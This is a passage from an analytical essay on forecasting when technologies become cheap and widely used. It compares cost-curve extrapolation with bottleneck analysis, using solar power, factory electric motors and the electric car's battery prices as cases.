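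At the average projected rate of 2.6 percent a year, solar costs would take 26 years to halve. At the actual rate of 15 percent, they halve in a little over four, so the average projection put the halving about 22 years too late. Even the fastest projection implied that halving would take more than 11 years. An analyst in 2010 who extended the 10 percent trend in module prices would have expected a halving in seven years, and would have been off by less than three years. Modules are only part of the cost of an installation, so the comparison is inexact, but the trend was public and the modellers could have used it.

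Way and colleagues blame some of the modellers' assumptions. Many models capped how fast solar could grow. Many also included a floor cost, below which the modelled price could not fall, but actual prices repeatedly fell below these floors. A model with a floor cannot produce a crossover date for any threshold below it.

The models have since improved. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared about 570 newer scenarios from 13 models with their own forecast for 2040, and 85 percent of the scenarios' solar costs were above the forecast's median. Most of that gap disappeared when they corrected the starting prices, because many modellers had used an outdated, much higher price. Even with the correct rate of decline for solar, a starting price twice the true one makes every forecast date nearly six years late. Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025) compiled 114 recent studies in *Clean technology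 cost projections* and still describe many solar and battery projections as too pessimistic.

Human experts did no better than the modellers. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared specialists' forecasts from structured surveys with forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law, and checked both against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The curves' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges. The middle of the curves' range was also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the institutes involved. The experts' ranges were also narrower than the curves' for most forecasts of 2030 costs, which is the overconfidence that the sceptics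 complain about.

Nearly all the cost forecasts in that study were too high, including those from the curves. In five of the six cases, costs fell faster than either the experts or the historical trend implied. Meng and colleagues suspect that government policy and market changes sped up the whole energy sector. If so, the six technologies are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead.

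Cost curves can also give dates that are too early. In Farmer and Lafond's much broader sample, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast at distances beyond 11 years, though few technologies had records long enough to test this. For wind power, Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that experts surveyed in 2015 failed to anticipate how fast costs would fall. In the five years or so to 2020, the learning rate for onshore wind was 35 to 46 percent, two to four times the long-term trend. An analyst who extended that rate would have expected very cheap wind power soon, but Baumgärtner and Farmer now expect the decline in costs to slow.

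Most of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers. J. Doyne Farmer of the University of Oxford co-wrote every hindcast study described here except Meng's, and Way, the lead author of the energy forecasts, co-wrote Meng's. The studies also share much of their data, which comes from a database of published cost curves. Curves that slope downward are more likely to be published, so the database probably makes technology look more predictable than it is.

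Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies probably also makes the errors in the table too small for a technology whose costs may not fall. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline, leaving 53 that did improve. They judged the decline from each technology's whole record, including years that a hindcast treats as unknown. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose over the period they covered. For decades, experts forecast American nuclear costs at about a third of what they turned out to be. A trend line drawn partway through might have done better, but the test cannot show this because it leaves nuclear electricity out.

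Solar also shows that a competitive price is weak evidence of mass use. In the same 2015 paper, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth trend of solar energy and found that it could supply 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They presented this as a rough exercise and warned that production strays from its trend more easily than cost does. Solar got cheaper sooner than their cost forecast implied, but in late 2026 it still supplies far less than a fifth of the world's energy, so the projection of its use was too early.

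### What a forecaster needs before using a curve

A forecaster first needs a cost curve, and most new technologies don't have one. A product that is not yet on sale has no price history, and a prototype's cost is a poor guide to the cost of making thousands. Most established technologies don't have a useful curve either. Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted cost of the vast majority of technologies stays roughly constant, so *r* is close to zero and the formula gives no meaningful date.

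*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes one way to get around the missing data. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much each project needs customising, and researchers then assign the design the learning rate of past technologies with similar ratings. When they tested this on onshore wind, solar panels and solar thermal plants, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 percent of the actual costs. This is promising, but all three technologies already had known histories. The method also gives only a learning rate, so estimating a date still requires a starting cost and a production forecast.

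The threshold also has to be known and stable. Solar power was an unusually easy case because coal, after inflation, costs about what it did in 1890, so forecasters could treat the price to beat as flat. If the rival is also improving, at a rate *s*, the crossover formula needs *r* − *s* in place of *r*. A technology that is four times too expensive and falls 10 percent a year in price catches a static rival in 14 years. If the rival's price falls 3 percent a year, catching up takes 20 years, and if it falls just as fast, the technology never catches up. Even for solar the right threshold is disputable, because sunlight is intermittent and a fair comparison with coal should include some of the cost of storage. The threshold is even harder to set for a product such as the electric car, because buyers weigh more than the battery price.

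Finally, the unit must mean the same thing over time. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is nearly ideal, although making power cleaner and safer has added costs that the unit does not reflect. A television set is a poor unit because a set today does far more than one from the 1950s, so a curve of price per set misses most of the improvement. Farmer and Lafond kept such cases because removing every doubtful one would have left them with little data. The problem is worse for performance measures invented for a particular purpose, such as AI test scores, which may have no natural unit.

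A forecaster who has all of these can still be misled by a product's total cost if part of it doesn't fall. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $40 never changes and the other $60 falls by 10 percent a year. Its price takes 18 years to halve, compared with seven if the whole cost fell at that rate, and it never drops below $40. In the early years this curve looks much like an ordinary exponential decline, so the difference may be hard to see before the price levels off. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, reports that different reasonable choices about how to split up costs and learning can change the projections substantially, even with the same learning rate.

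Baumgärtner and Farmer think onshore wind has this problem. They split the cost of a wind farm into the turbine and everything else, which is mostly installation, connection and permits. Turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper each year since 1980, but the rest has not become cheaper in almost three decades, probably because larger turbines are harder to put up. The cost of wind power should therefore approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, and still be around $43 in 2050. Solar panels and their installation, by contrast, have both become about 12 percent cheaper each year.

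Farmer was also an author of the 2021 paper that found no good evidence for floor costs. The two positions are compatible, because earlier modellers had assumed their floors, while the wind floor comes from the record of a particular component. But the wind floor is also an extrapolation. If someone finds a cheaper way to install large turbines, $30 wind power would eventually arrive, but the present curve can't be used to predict when.

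## The case for dating technologies by their bottlenecks

In Baumgärtner and Farmer's wind farm example, turbines keep getting cheaper but installation does not, so installation will eventually determine the price. Forecasters who look for bottlenecks think most technologies follow this pattern, so they try to identify which part will be ready last. They usually count a technology as having arrived when it is in mass use, or at least has a dominant share of the market.

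### Why the whole comes later than its parts

Suppose a product needs five parts, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of being ready by year 10. The chance that all five are ready by then is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. A forecaster who looks at the parts one at a time could easily give the product a 50 percent chance of being ready by year 10, when that is close to the earliest plausible date.

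Now suppose that the date for each part follows a bell curve with an average of year 10 and a standard deviation of 4 years. On average, the last of five such dates falls 1.16 standard deviations after year 10, in year 14.7. Each forecast is unbiased, but their shared average is almost five years too early as a forecast for the whole technology. If the standard deviation is 8 years, the error is more than nine years. The number of parts matters less: with a standard deviation of 4 years, the last date averages year 12.3 for two parts and year 16.2 for ten.

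The date when the last part arrives is also a little easier to predict than the date for any single part, with a standard deviation of 2.7 years instead of 4. If forecasters have judged the parts correctly, the product will be late but its date will not be especially hard to predict, which is the opposite of what the sceptics expect.

In practice, the parts are rarely independent. The same investors may pay for several of them, and a better computer chip may speed up all five. When the parts' dates are correlated, the last date falls closer to the others.

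| Correlation between any two parts | Chance all five are ready by year 10 | Average date of the last part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | year 14.7 |
| 0.5 | 17% | year 13.3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | year 11.5 |
| 1 | 50% | year 10 |

At a correlation of 0.5, about 30 percent of the delay disappears. The standard deviation of the date rises from 2.7 years to 3.4, because the parts tend to speed up or slow down together.

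These figures apply if people work on all the parts at the same time. But the makers of one part often won't start until the others exist, because they would have nobody to sell to before then. If work on the fifth part begins only when the other four are ready, and takes five years, the product arrives around year 19.

### The old technology improves too

Historians described bottlenecks long before anyone tried to forecast with them. In *Networks of Power*, his 1983 history of electric power, Thomas Hughes borrowed the military term "reverse salient", a stretch of an advancing front that has fallen behind the rest. He used it for the component that holds back the others in a growing technological system, so engineers concentrate on it. Early power stations, for example, sold direct current, which could not travel far without heavy losses. Engineers who cannot fix a reverse salient sometimes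 replace the system around it, as they did here with alternating current.

Adner and Kapoor (2016) turned the idea into predictions in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*. They distinguish a product's performance "as developed", which depends on its own components and design, from its performance "as used", which also depends on its complements. An electric car may be excellent as developed but poor as used if drivers have nowhere to charge it. Buyers care about performance as used, so a crossover date estimated by comparing only the two products will be too early whenever the new product's complements are behind.

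The old technology also has complements, and its makers keep improving it. A better engine or a cleaner fuel, for example, can get more out of a petrol car. Adner and Kapoor therefore treat substitution as a race between two ecosystems, each made up of a technology and everything it needs to be useful. They identify four regimes by comparing the difficulties the new ecosystem still has to overcome with the room left to improve the old one.

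| Difficulties facing the new technology | Room to improve the old one | Regime | Predicted pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Little | Creative destruction | Fastest |
| Small | Much | Robust coexistence | Gradual, with a long period of sharing the market |
| Large | Little | Illusion of resilience | Little change until the difficulties end, then fast |
| Large | Much | Robust resilience | Slowest |

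Kapoor and Adner (2016), in *Right Tech, Wrong Time*, recommend this analysis to managers who want to know how quickly a technology will change. An improved light bulb plugs into existing wiring, so buyers benefit at once. High-definition television needed much more than a better set, and *Right Tech, Wrong Time* says the rest of its ecosystem took 30 years to arrive after the pioneering work of the 1980s. A cost curve for television screens would not have shown that delay.

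Adner and Kapoor's evidence comes from lithography equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. Ten new generations of these machines came out between 1972 and 2009, and Adner and Kapoor looked at how long each took, from its first commercial sale, to win the dominant share of the market. Some generations took over quickly, others slowly, and some never did. In all ten cases the new machines were better as developed, and buyers knew about them and wanted higher performance, so ignorance or reluctance cannot explain the differences in pace. They report that the pace followed the predicted order.

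That is good evidence that complements matter and weaker evidence that anyone can forecast with them. Ten transitions in one industry is a small sample, and the buyers were unusually expert. Adner and Kapoor also assessed the difficulties after they knew how most of the transitions had turned out, so they could easily have judged a difficulty large because the technology was slow. Even taken at face value, the framework ranks transitions by speed but does not predict how many years they will take. It also measures speed from the first sale, a date the forecaster has to find some other way.

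### Buyers who wait for something better

A technology can have all its parts and a competitive price and still sell slowly, because buyers expect it to improve. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg made this argument in *On technological expectations* (1976). He thought economists studying how fast firms adopt a new technology had neglected what those firms expect of future innovation. Rosenberg (1982) wrote in *Inside the black box*, which reprints the essay, that new products "are often highly imperfect and are known to be so".

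An example shows how long the wait can be. Suppose a machine lasts indefinitely and saves its owner $10,000 a year, and the buyer can borrow at 5 percent. If the price is stable, the machine is worth buying below $200,000, since the savings then cover the interest. If the price is falling by 10 percent a year, someone who buys now also gives up the next price cut. It is better to wait until the savings cover both the interest and the price cut, which together are 15 percent of the price. That happens at about $67,000, and the price takes 11 years to fall that far from $200,000.

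A forecaster who put the threshold at $200,000 would therefore be 11 years too early for mass use, even with a perfect cost curve and a correct estimate of what the machine is worth. If the price falls by 50 percent a year, the wait is under five years, so this too makes fast-improving technologies easier to date. Real buyers probably wait less, because machines wear out and competitors may get ahead. But Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, tested a model of firms that expect improvements on data and found support for Rosenberg's argument.

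### The slow spread of the electric motor

The electric motor in American factories is a well-documented example of a technology held back by everything around it. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machines the next year. Electric motors supplied under 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929 (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

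Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts under the factory ceiling, and belts ran down from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and the whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were working. At first, factory owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. In the 1890s some moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. The final step was "unit drive", a separate motor for every machine.

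Unit drive saved energy, but energy was only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. The larger gain came from a freer factory layout. Owners could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and stop one machine without stopping the rest. In 1901 an engineering professor summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20 or 30 percent, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

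By 1904, according to Devine, most observers believed that unit drive would eventually take over nearly all large tools. One of them, G. S. Dunn, was "perfectly confident" that it would soon spread even to very small machines. Unit drive did not become the most common method until the 1920s. Dunn gave no year, but few readers in 1904 would have taken "soon" to mean fifteen or twenty years.

Electric drive still lacked several things in 1904. The engineer F. B. Duncan argued at the time that it would make no lasting progress until manufacturers completely redesigned their machine tools around the motor. The largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their models by then, yet a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors only as a trend. Factories also lacked cheap power from outside. In 1909 they generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves, which many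 small firms could not afford to do. By 1919 utilities supplied the electricity for 57 percent, partly because the steam turbine had cut their costs.

The economist Paul David blamed the slow electrification of factories mostly on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" (*The Dynamo and the Computer*, 1990, quoted in Pethokoukis, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, 2023). He added that the new kind of factory needed architects and electrical engineers with experience of it, which they could gain only by building such factories in many industries and places.

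Devine's figures support David. Factories had 18.6 million horsepower of drive capacity in 1909 and 29.4 million in 1919. Subtracting electric motors leaves about 14 million horsepower of older equipment in both years. Manufacturers had electrified by adding motors as they grew and had hardly reduced their stock of steam engines and water wheels.

An analyst in 1909 could have used this to forecast a date. If all later growth was electric and the older equipment stayed in place, motors would reach half of total capacity once capacity had grown by another 50 percent. At the growth rate of the previous decade, that would have happened in 1915. Motors passed half in about 1918, so the forecast would have been about three years too early. But it depends heavily on the assumption that all growth would be electric. Motors had made up only about half of the growth between 1899 and 1909, and an analyst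 who expected that to continue would have concluded that they might never reach half of the total.

Other causes could not have been on an engineer's list of missing parts in 1904. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the jump partly to unit drive and partly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which followed a war and two immigration laws and left industrial wages 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave firms a reason to reorganise, and during the investment boom of the 1920s they put up new buildings to do it in.

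David wrote his 1990 article to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. He pointed out that an observer in 1900 was as far from Edison's lamp as he was from the first microprocessor. The surge in factory productivity began about 40 years after the lamp, so the parallel, taken literally, puts the computer's productivity surge around 2010. Productivity growth picked up in the 1990s. Pethokoukis thinks this made David look prescient, and David was right about the direction, but a date based on his comparison would have been more than ten years too late.

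### Incomplete lists, workarounds and earliest dates

In hindsight, every late technology has a bottleneck, because some part always came last. The claim that a technology arrives when its last missing part does can be proved wrong only if someone names the parts beforehand, as the computer scientist Frederick Brooks did for virtual reality in the 1990s. Most of the historical cases, including the electric motor, come from people who already knew how the technology had turned out.

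Lists of bottlenecks made in advance are also incomplete. Rosenberg recounts in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to patent the laser, on the grounds that light waves had never mattered to communications. The laser was no use to the telephone business until optical fibre existed. The first transatlantic fibre cable, laid in 1988, carried 40,000 conversations at once, against 138 for the best cable of 1966. Baird made a similar mistake in 1971 when he judged that the Picturephone had become practical. He considered only the equipment, but customers still lacked a cheap service and other people to call.

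Leaving parts off the list changes the forecast only slightly if they resemble the listed ones. Adding two more parts like the first five moves the date of the last part from year 14.7 to 15.4, and forecasters can allow for that. But people often leave a part off because nobody is working on it yet, and such a part is likely to arrive later than the rest. One unlisted part due around year 20 delays the product to about year 20. Forecasters do best to draw up the list after people have started using early versions, as Duncan did. He knew that the tools needed redesigning because engineers had already tried attaching motors to the old ones.

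Parts on the list can turn out to be unnecessary. In 1901 many engineers thought that the cheap alternating-current motor needed an efficient way to vary its speed before every machine could have one. Nobody had to solve this problem, because factories moved to specialised machines that ran at nearly constant speeds and had less need for variation. Similarly, hybrid cars gained market share faster than fully electric cars because they needed no new infrastructure, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What makes emerging technologies click*. Chip makers kept to Moore's law despite repeated delays to new lithography machines, largely by improving the machines they had.

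Experts sometimes identify a real obstacle but misjudge its size. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called gas turbines impractical for aircraft because it decided they would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when piston engines weighed little more than one. Within a year, as Rosenberg relates, the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. A forecast based on the committee's bottleneck would have dated the jet engine far too late.

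A forecaster can allow for workarounds by counting the ways to do each job. If each of the five parts has two independent routes, either of which is enough, the median date for the product falls from year 14.5 to year 11.4. Listing what the product must do, rather than the devices that would do it, also helps. But this would not have caught the speed problem, since the need itself went away.

A list of bottlenecks gives an earliest date more readily than an expected one. Once the last part is ready, buyers may still wait for a better model, and owners may keep their old equipment until it wears out. A forecaster who treats the date the last part is ready as the date of mass use will therefore usually be too early. An earliest date is still useful. AT&T could have saved much of its $500 million if someone had convinced it that mass use was impossible before 1990. To get an expected date, a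 forecaster can give each part a range of years, work out when the last one is likely to be ready, and add an estimate of how long buyers will take.

The forecaster still needs a date for every part to make that calculation. If a part has a price history, the forecaster can estimate its date from its cost curve, with the errors that Farmer and Lafond measured. If a part depends on a discovery, the forecaster can justify only the sceptics' wide range, and if that part is likely to come last, the product's date will be about as uncertain. The same is true of the limits on power, chips and data that some forecasters expect to delay AI.

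## Would the battery price curve have dated the electric car?

The electric car tests both methods, because the battery was its slowest part to develop and analysts can plot what batteries cost. The dates set for it were also unusually firm, because California regulators wrote them into law in 1990.

### The California mandate

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, required cars with no exhaust emissions to make up 2 percent of each large carmaker's sales from 1998, 5 percent from 2001 and 10 percent from 2003. At the time, battery cars were the only realistic candidates. The board's staff had earlier concluded in an internal report that battery cars held little promise, because lead-acid batteries cost too much and stored too little energy. *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008), a history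 that draws on about 50 interviews, reports that the staff became more hopeful after driving the Impact, a prototype that General Motors unveiled in January 1990.

The staff did little analysis before choosing the dates. They thought 2 percent in 1998 was feasible, and added the higher quotas to show that the board was serious. They believed that at 10 percent the market would grow without further help, so the quotas amounted to a forecast of mass use by 2003. Their best estimate was that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a comparable petrol car. Andrew Wortman, a board member with a background in industry, objected that owners would have to spend three or four thousand dollars on new batteries every 15 months. Nobody seconded his motion to drop the quotas.

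By the mid-1990s the staff were more confident. They expected a commercially viable electric car by 1998 and thought that within three to five years it would cost no more to own than a conventional one, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Air Resources Board Urged to Keep "Zero-Emission" Standards on Track*. But in December 1995 a panel of battery experts told the board that advanced batteries were unlikely to be ready in time for the first quotas. In 1996 the board suspended the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept the one for 2003. Its announcement, *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*, assured Californians that more than 800,000 electric vehicles would be on the state's roads by 2010. About 1,200 were registered at the time.

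When the California Air Resources Board reviewed its zero-emission vehicle rule in September 2000, there were about 2,300 electric cars. Carmakers had built the demonstration cars they owed the state and then stopped, according to the board's *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions*. The fleet would have had to grow by 80 percent a year for ten years to reach 800,000 by 2010.

A second battery panel had reported that June, and its findings explain why carmakers stopped. Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur (2000), in *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles*, estimated that nickel-metal hydride batteries, the most advanced type ready for production, would cost $9,500 to $13,000 per car in the quantities the 2003 quota required. Even at more than 100,000 packs a year, they would cost $7,000 to $9,000, about $5,000 too much for an electric car to match the lifetime cost of a petrol car. Lithium-ion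 batteries would cost even more at low volumes and typically lasted only two to four years. The panel thought a breakthrough that cut costs substantially was unlikely in the next six to eight years.

The California Air Resources Board voted unanimously to keep the 2003 quota anyway. Its *Summary of Board Meeting* (2000) reports that staff accepted that electric cars would cost significantly more in 2003 but thought they could compete on lifetime cost once carmakers built them in volume. The carmakers' lobby pointed out that the staff's estimate of the extra cost had risen from $1,350 to more than $20,000, in a statement in The Auto Channel's *ARB Staff Report Concludes Electric Vehicle Costs Are Significantly Higher* (2000).

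Fritz Kalhammer, who chaired the 2000 panel, had co-written a technical magazine article about batteries that he and his colleagues expected to give electric cars unprecedented performance from around 2000 (Kalhammer, Kozawa and colleagues, 1996). His panel later found that the batteries performed well in nearly all of the about 1,400 cars that had them. The 1996 forecast was roughly right about performance, but it was no guide to when people would buy the cars, because the remaining obstacle was cost.

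Forecasters kept naming dates that were too early. Shepard's *EPRI Releases New Electric-Drive Vehicle Study* (2003) reported that the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies, expected fuel and maintenance savings to offset the higher price of electric-drive vehicles by the end of the decade. In 2007 another expert panel told the California Air Resources Board that mass sales still needed significant research and investment, according to the board's *ARB Hears Progress Report on Technology for Zero-Emission Vehicles*.

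Electric cars did reach mass use. People worldwide bought more than 20 million in 2025, a quarter of all new cars, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). In *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026), the agency expects that share to reach 29 percent in 2026, one percentage point more than it projected in May.

These figures include plug-in hybrids, which also burn petrol and would not have met the 1990 definition. Battery-only cars made up 65 percent of electric sales in 2025, or about 16 percent of all new cars. Electric sales have grown by about 3.5 million a year since 2021, so battery-only cars probably passed 10 percent of world sales in about 2023. Measured against that date, California's 2003 quota has a timing error of +20 years, and the wait was 2.5 times as long as forecast. The comparison is loose because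 the quota covered a single state, while the 2023 date is for world sales.

### The curve an analyst had in 1990

Lithium-ion cells went on sale in 1991, the year after the board voted, so an analyst in 1990 had no price record for the battery that would make electric cars competitive.

A 1989 study cited by Collantes and Sperling put the price of lead-acid batteries at about $95 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage. That is something over $200 in today's money, or about a seventh of what a lithium-ion pack cost in 2010. Judged by price per kWh alone, the battery for the electric car would have been ready before the mandate existed, but lead-acid batteries were heavy and wore out quickly. According to Anderman and colleagues, even the improved versions of 2000 would have made up half or more of a car's weight to give it a range of 75 to 100 miles.

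An analyst could have used the batteries' short life to set a cost threshold for the electric car. Roger Smith, the chairman of General Motors, said in 1990 that the Impact would need a new $1,500 battery pack about every 20,000 miles, or 7.5 cents a mile. The California staff later put electricity at 1.5 cents a mile and petrol and oil at 5 cents. The Impact therefore cost about 9 cents a mile to run, against 5 for a petrol car. Smith thought a battery that lasted 50,000 miles would close the gap, and it would have cut the Impact's running cost to 4.5 cents a mile. By that threshold, battery cost per mile had to fall 2.5-fold, ignoring any difference in the price of the cars themselves.

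An analyst could have taken a rate of decline from the price curve for older kinds of battery. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) cites an estimate that the cost of storing energy, mostly in lead-acid batteries, fell by 3.1 percent a year. At that rate, a 2.5-fold fall starting in 1990 would take until 2019. A forecast of 2019 would have been much better than any the regulators made, but largely by luck, because a lead-acid pack that met the cost threshold would still have been too heavy. The analyst could safely have concluded only that a competitive electric car by 1998 was very unlikely.

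The staff predicted the direction of battery progress better than its timing. They knew that lead-acid would not be good enough, and expected the electronics industry and the mandate to bring massive improvements in other batteries. Lithium-ion cells did spread through portable electronics before they reached cars. But in 1990 the staff could not say which battery would succeed, so they had no price curve to extend, and the sceptics' point about discoveries fully applied.

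### The curves an analyst had in 2010

By 2010 lithium-ion batteries had almost twenty years of price history, and carmakers were starting to put them in cars. The research firm BloombergNEF began tracking pack prices that year, when the average was $1,474 per kWh in 2025 dollars. By 2025 it was $108 (McKerracher, 2025, *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*).

Analysts commonly use $100 per kWh as the threshold for a competitive electric car. Someone in 2010 could have worked out a similar threshold from the 2000 panel's figures. By those figures, a pack of about 30 kWh had to cost $2,000 to $4,000 to match a petrol car's lifetime cost, which is roughly $120 to $240 per kWh in today's money.

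The price has to fall 15-fold to get from $1,474 to $100. When it reaches $100 depends on the yearly rate of decline, and published rates for lithium-ion cells range from 8.8 to 29 percent. Ziegler and Trancik reconciled the data behind those rates and arrived at 13 percent. The table applies these and two older rates to the 2010 pack price, using the same crossover formula as for solar panels.

| Yearly fall in price | Source of the rate | Packs reach $100 in | Price implied for 2025 |
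|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | Fastest published rate | 2018 | $9 |
| 16% | Actual pack prices, 2010 to 2025 | 2025 | $108 |
| 13% | Ziegler and Trancik, 1992 to 2016 | 2029 | $182 |
| 9.9% | Cell prices, 1998 to 2005 | 2036 | $309 |
| 8.8% | Slowest published rate | 2039 | $370 |
| 5.4% | Cell prices, 2002 to 2005 | 2059 | $641 |

The reconciled rate does fairly well. Packs for electric cars, rather than for all uses, first averaged less than $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2024, so the forecast of 2029 was five years too late. Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives a standard deviation of six to eight years for a forecast like this, so an error of this size is ordinary.

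But nobody had the reconciled rate in 2010, since it includes six later years of prices. The two rates based on data ending in 2005 are closer to what an analyst would have found. They give 2036 and 2059, which are 12 and 35 years later than 2024, errors as large as California's but in the opposite direction. The analyst could have seen that the 2059 forecast was unreliable, because a 48-year forecast from three years of data has a standard deviation of more than 30 years under the same formula, even if the yearly shocks are independent. Deutsche Bank analysts reported a rate of 14 percent for laptop batteries, which would have given 2028. The accuracy of a forecast made in 2010 therefore depended mostly on which rate the analyst picked.

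### Why the published rates disagree

Ziegler and Trancik gathered 25 series of lithium-ion cell prices to find out why the rates differ so much. Some series cover only cylindrical cells, which cost less per kWh than other shapes, while others average all shapes. Only some researchers corrected for inflation. Some researchers also compared the price of cylindrical cells with the output of all cells, which lowers the learning rate by almost four percentage points.

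The learning rate also depends on the period chosen. Ziegler and Trancik calculated a rate for every period of seven or more years between 1991 and 2016, and the results covered nearly the whole range that other researchers had published. Two analysts using the same price data could disagree by a decade about the crossover date only because they started in different years. Longer periods gave more consistent results, which is a reason to use the longest record available.

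The fastest rate seems to come from a short series that covered only cells for cars. Japanese government figures list these cells separately from 2012, and their price fell much faster than most other lithium-ion prices until 2015, then more slowly. Car batteries were a new product, and their price started high and fell part of the way to that of laptop batteries. This may be why pack prices fell by 16 percent a year after 2010, while the long-run rate for cells was 13 percent. Packs also contain wiring, cooling and electronics, which made up about a fifth of the price of an electric-car pack in 2025. Cell rates are therefore an imperfect guide to pack prices, and the 2029 forecast is accurate partly because it combines a rate for one product with a starting price for another.

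Price per kWh also ignores a battery's size, which matters to drivers. Between 1991 and 2018 the best cells went from storing about 200 watt-hours per litre to more than 700, so a battery of the same size could take a car more than three times as far. When Ziegler and Trancik counted this gain along with price, the estimated yearly improvement rose from 13 to 17 percent. They weighted the two equally, which they admit is arbitrary. The same adjustment would have helped in 1990, because price per kWh doesn't account for the bulk of lead-acid batteries.

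### Prices since the threshold

In its 2026 survey, published on 1 December, BloombergNEF reported that the average battery pack price had risen 5 percent to $117 per kWh, the second increase since the survey began, after one in 2022 (Kothari, *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*). The price of packs for electric cars rose 2 percent to $104 per kWh.

A year earlier the firm had expected prices to fall again in 2026, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). An earlier, longer-range forecast missed by more. In late 2021 the firm forecast an average below $100 by 2024, as Energy-Storage.news reported at the time. The 2024 average was $115, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025), and the average still has not gone below $100. The firm probably has the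 best price data, but its three-year forecast was at least three years too early.

Even the date when electric-car packs crossed $100 per kWh is less certain than it looks. In December 2025, BloombergNEF put that year's average at $99. The increase in the new survey implies that the same packs cost about $102, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). The figures probably differ because BloombergNEF adjusts old prices for inflation each year but the $100 threshold stays fixed. The threshold's real value therefore depends on which year's dollars are used, and a price near it can cross more than once.

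Evelina Stoikou, who runs the survey, told Kothari that supply and policy can move prices for a year or so but typically don't change their course over five or ten years. The firm expects prices to fall again in 2027, though more gradually than before. If it is right, an analyst who now extends the 16 percent rate from 2010 to 2025 will get dates that are too early.

### Governments moved the curve

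Governments helped produce the price curve that analysts extended, and some of them had acted on their own forecasts. The California mandate revived battery research, according to the National Academies. In January 1991 Chrysler, Ford and General Motors formed a consortium to develop batteries for electric cars. It spent $189 million in its first phase, half of it public. The second phase, from 1996 to 2000, had an expected budget of $106 million and included work on lithium-ion batteries, according to the National Research Council.

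It is hard to say how much the consortium lowered the price of lithium-ion batteries. Ziegler, Trancik and a colleague later estimated that research and development caused more than half of the fall in cell costs between the early 1990s and the early 2010s, mostly through better chemistry and materials. Economies of scale came second (Chandler 2021, *The reasons behind lithium-ion batteries' rapid cost decline*). So research money can lower battery prices. But the estimate combines private and public research, and the consortium was one sponsor among many.

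Governments can also lower prices by raising production. Suppose subsidies and quotas led factories to make four times as many batteries in total as they otherwise would have. Under Wright's law, with the 20 percent learning rate that Ziegler and Trancik measured, the price would be 36 percent lower, and at a 13 percent yearly decline it would reach any given level about three years sooner. This assumes that production causes the whole fall in price, but the wartime evidence suggests it causes only about half.

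Most of the extra production has been Chinese. Buyers in China bought more than 13 million electric cars in 2025, six in ten of the world total. Under a national trade-in scheme, they could get 20,000 yuan (about $2,750) towards an electric car or 15,000 yuan towards a petrol one. When several cities suspended the scheme in July 2025, electric sales fell 10 percent from the month before, according to the IEA. Chinese factories have also made more cells than the country needs, and the resulting competition helped cut the price of packs for storing grid power by 45 percent in 2025. No learning curve predicts a fall that large in one year. McKerracher thinks innovation also explains part of the long decline, since thinner profit margins alone cannot account for it.

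In 2026 several of these forces reversed. Demand for grid storage in China exceeded supply, and the price of storage packs rose 23 percent. The Chinese government reduced tax rebates on battery exports and began taxing battery consumption. In North America, tariffs and the cost of building local factories raised the average pack price 16 percent to $145, compared with $88 in China. Lithium cost more than twice as much at the start of the year as it had a year earlier, according to the IEA.

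An analyst in 2010 could not have inferred any of this from past prices. Wright's law needs a production forecast, which would have required forecasting Chinese industrial policy. Moore's law would have required assuming that future governments would affect prices about as much as past ones had.

### From cheap batteries to common cars

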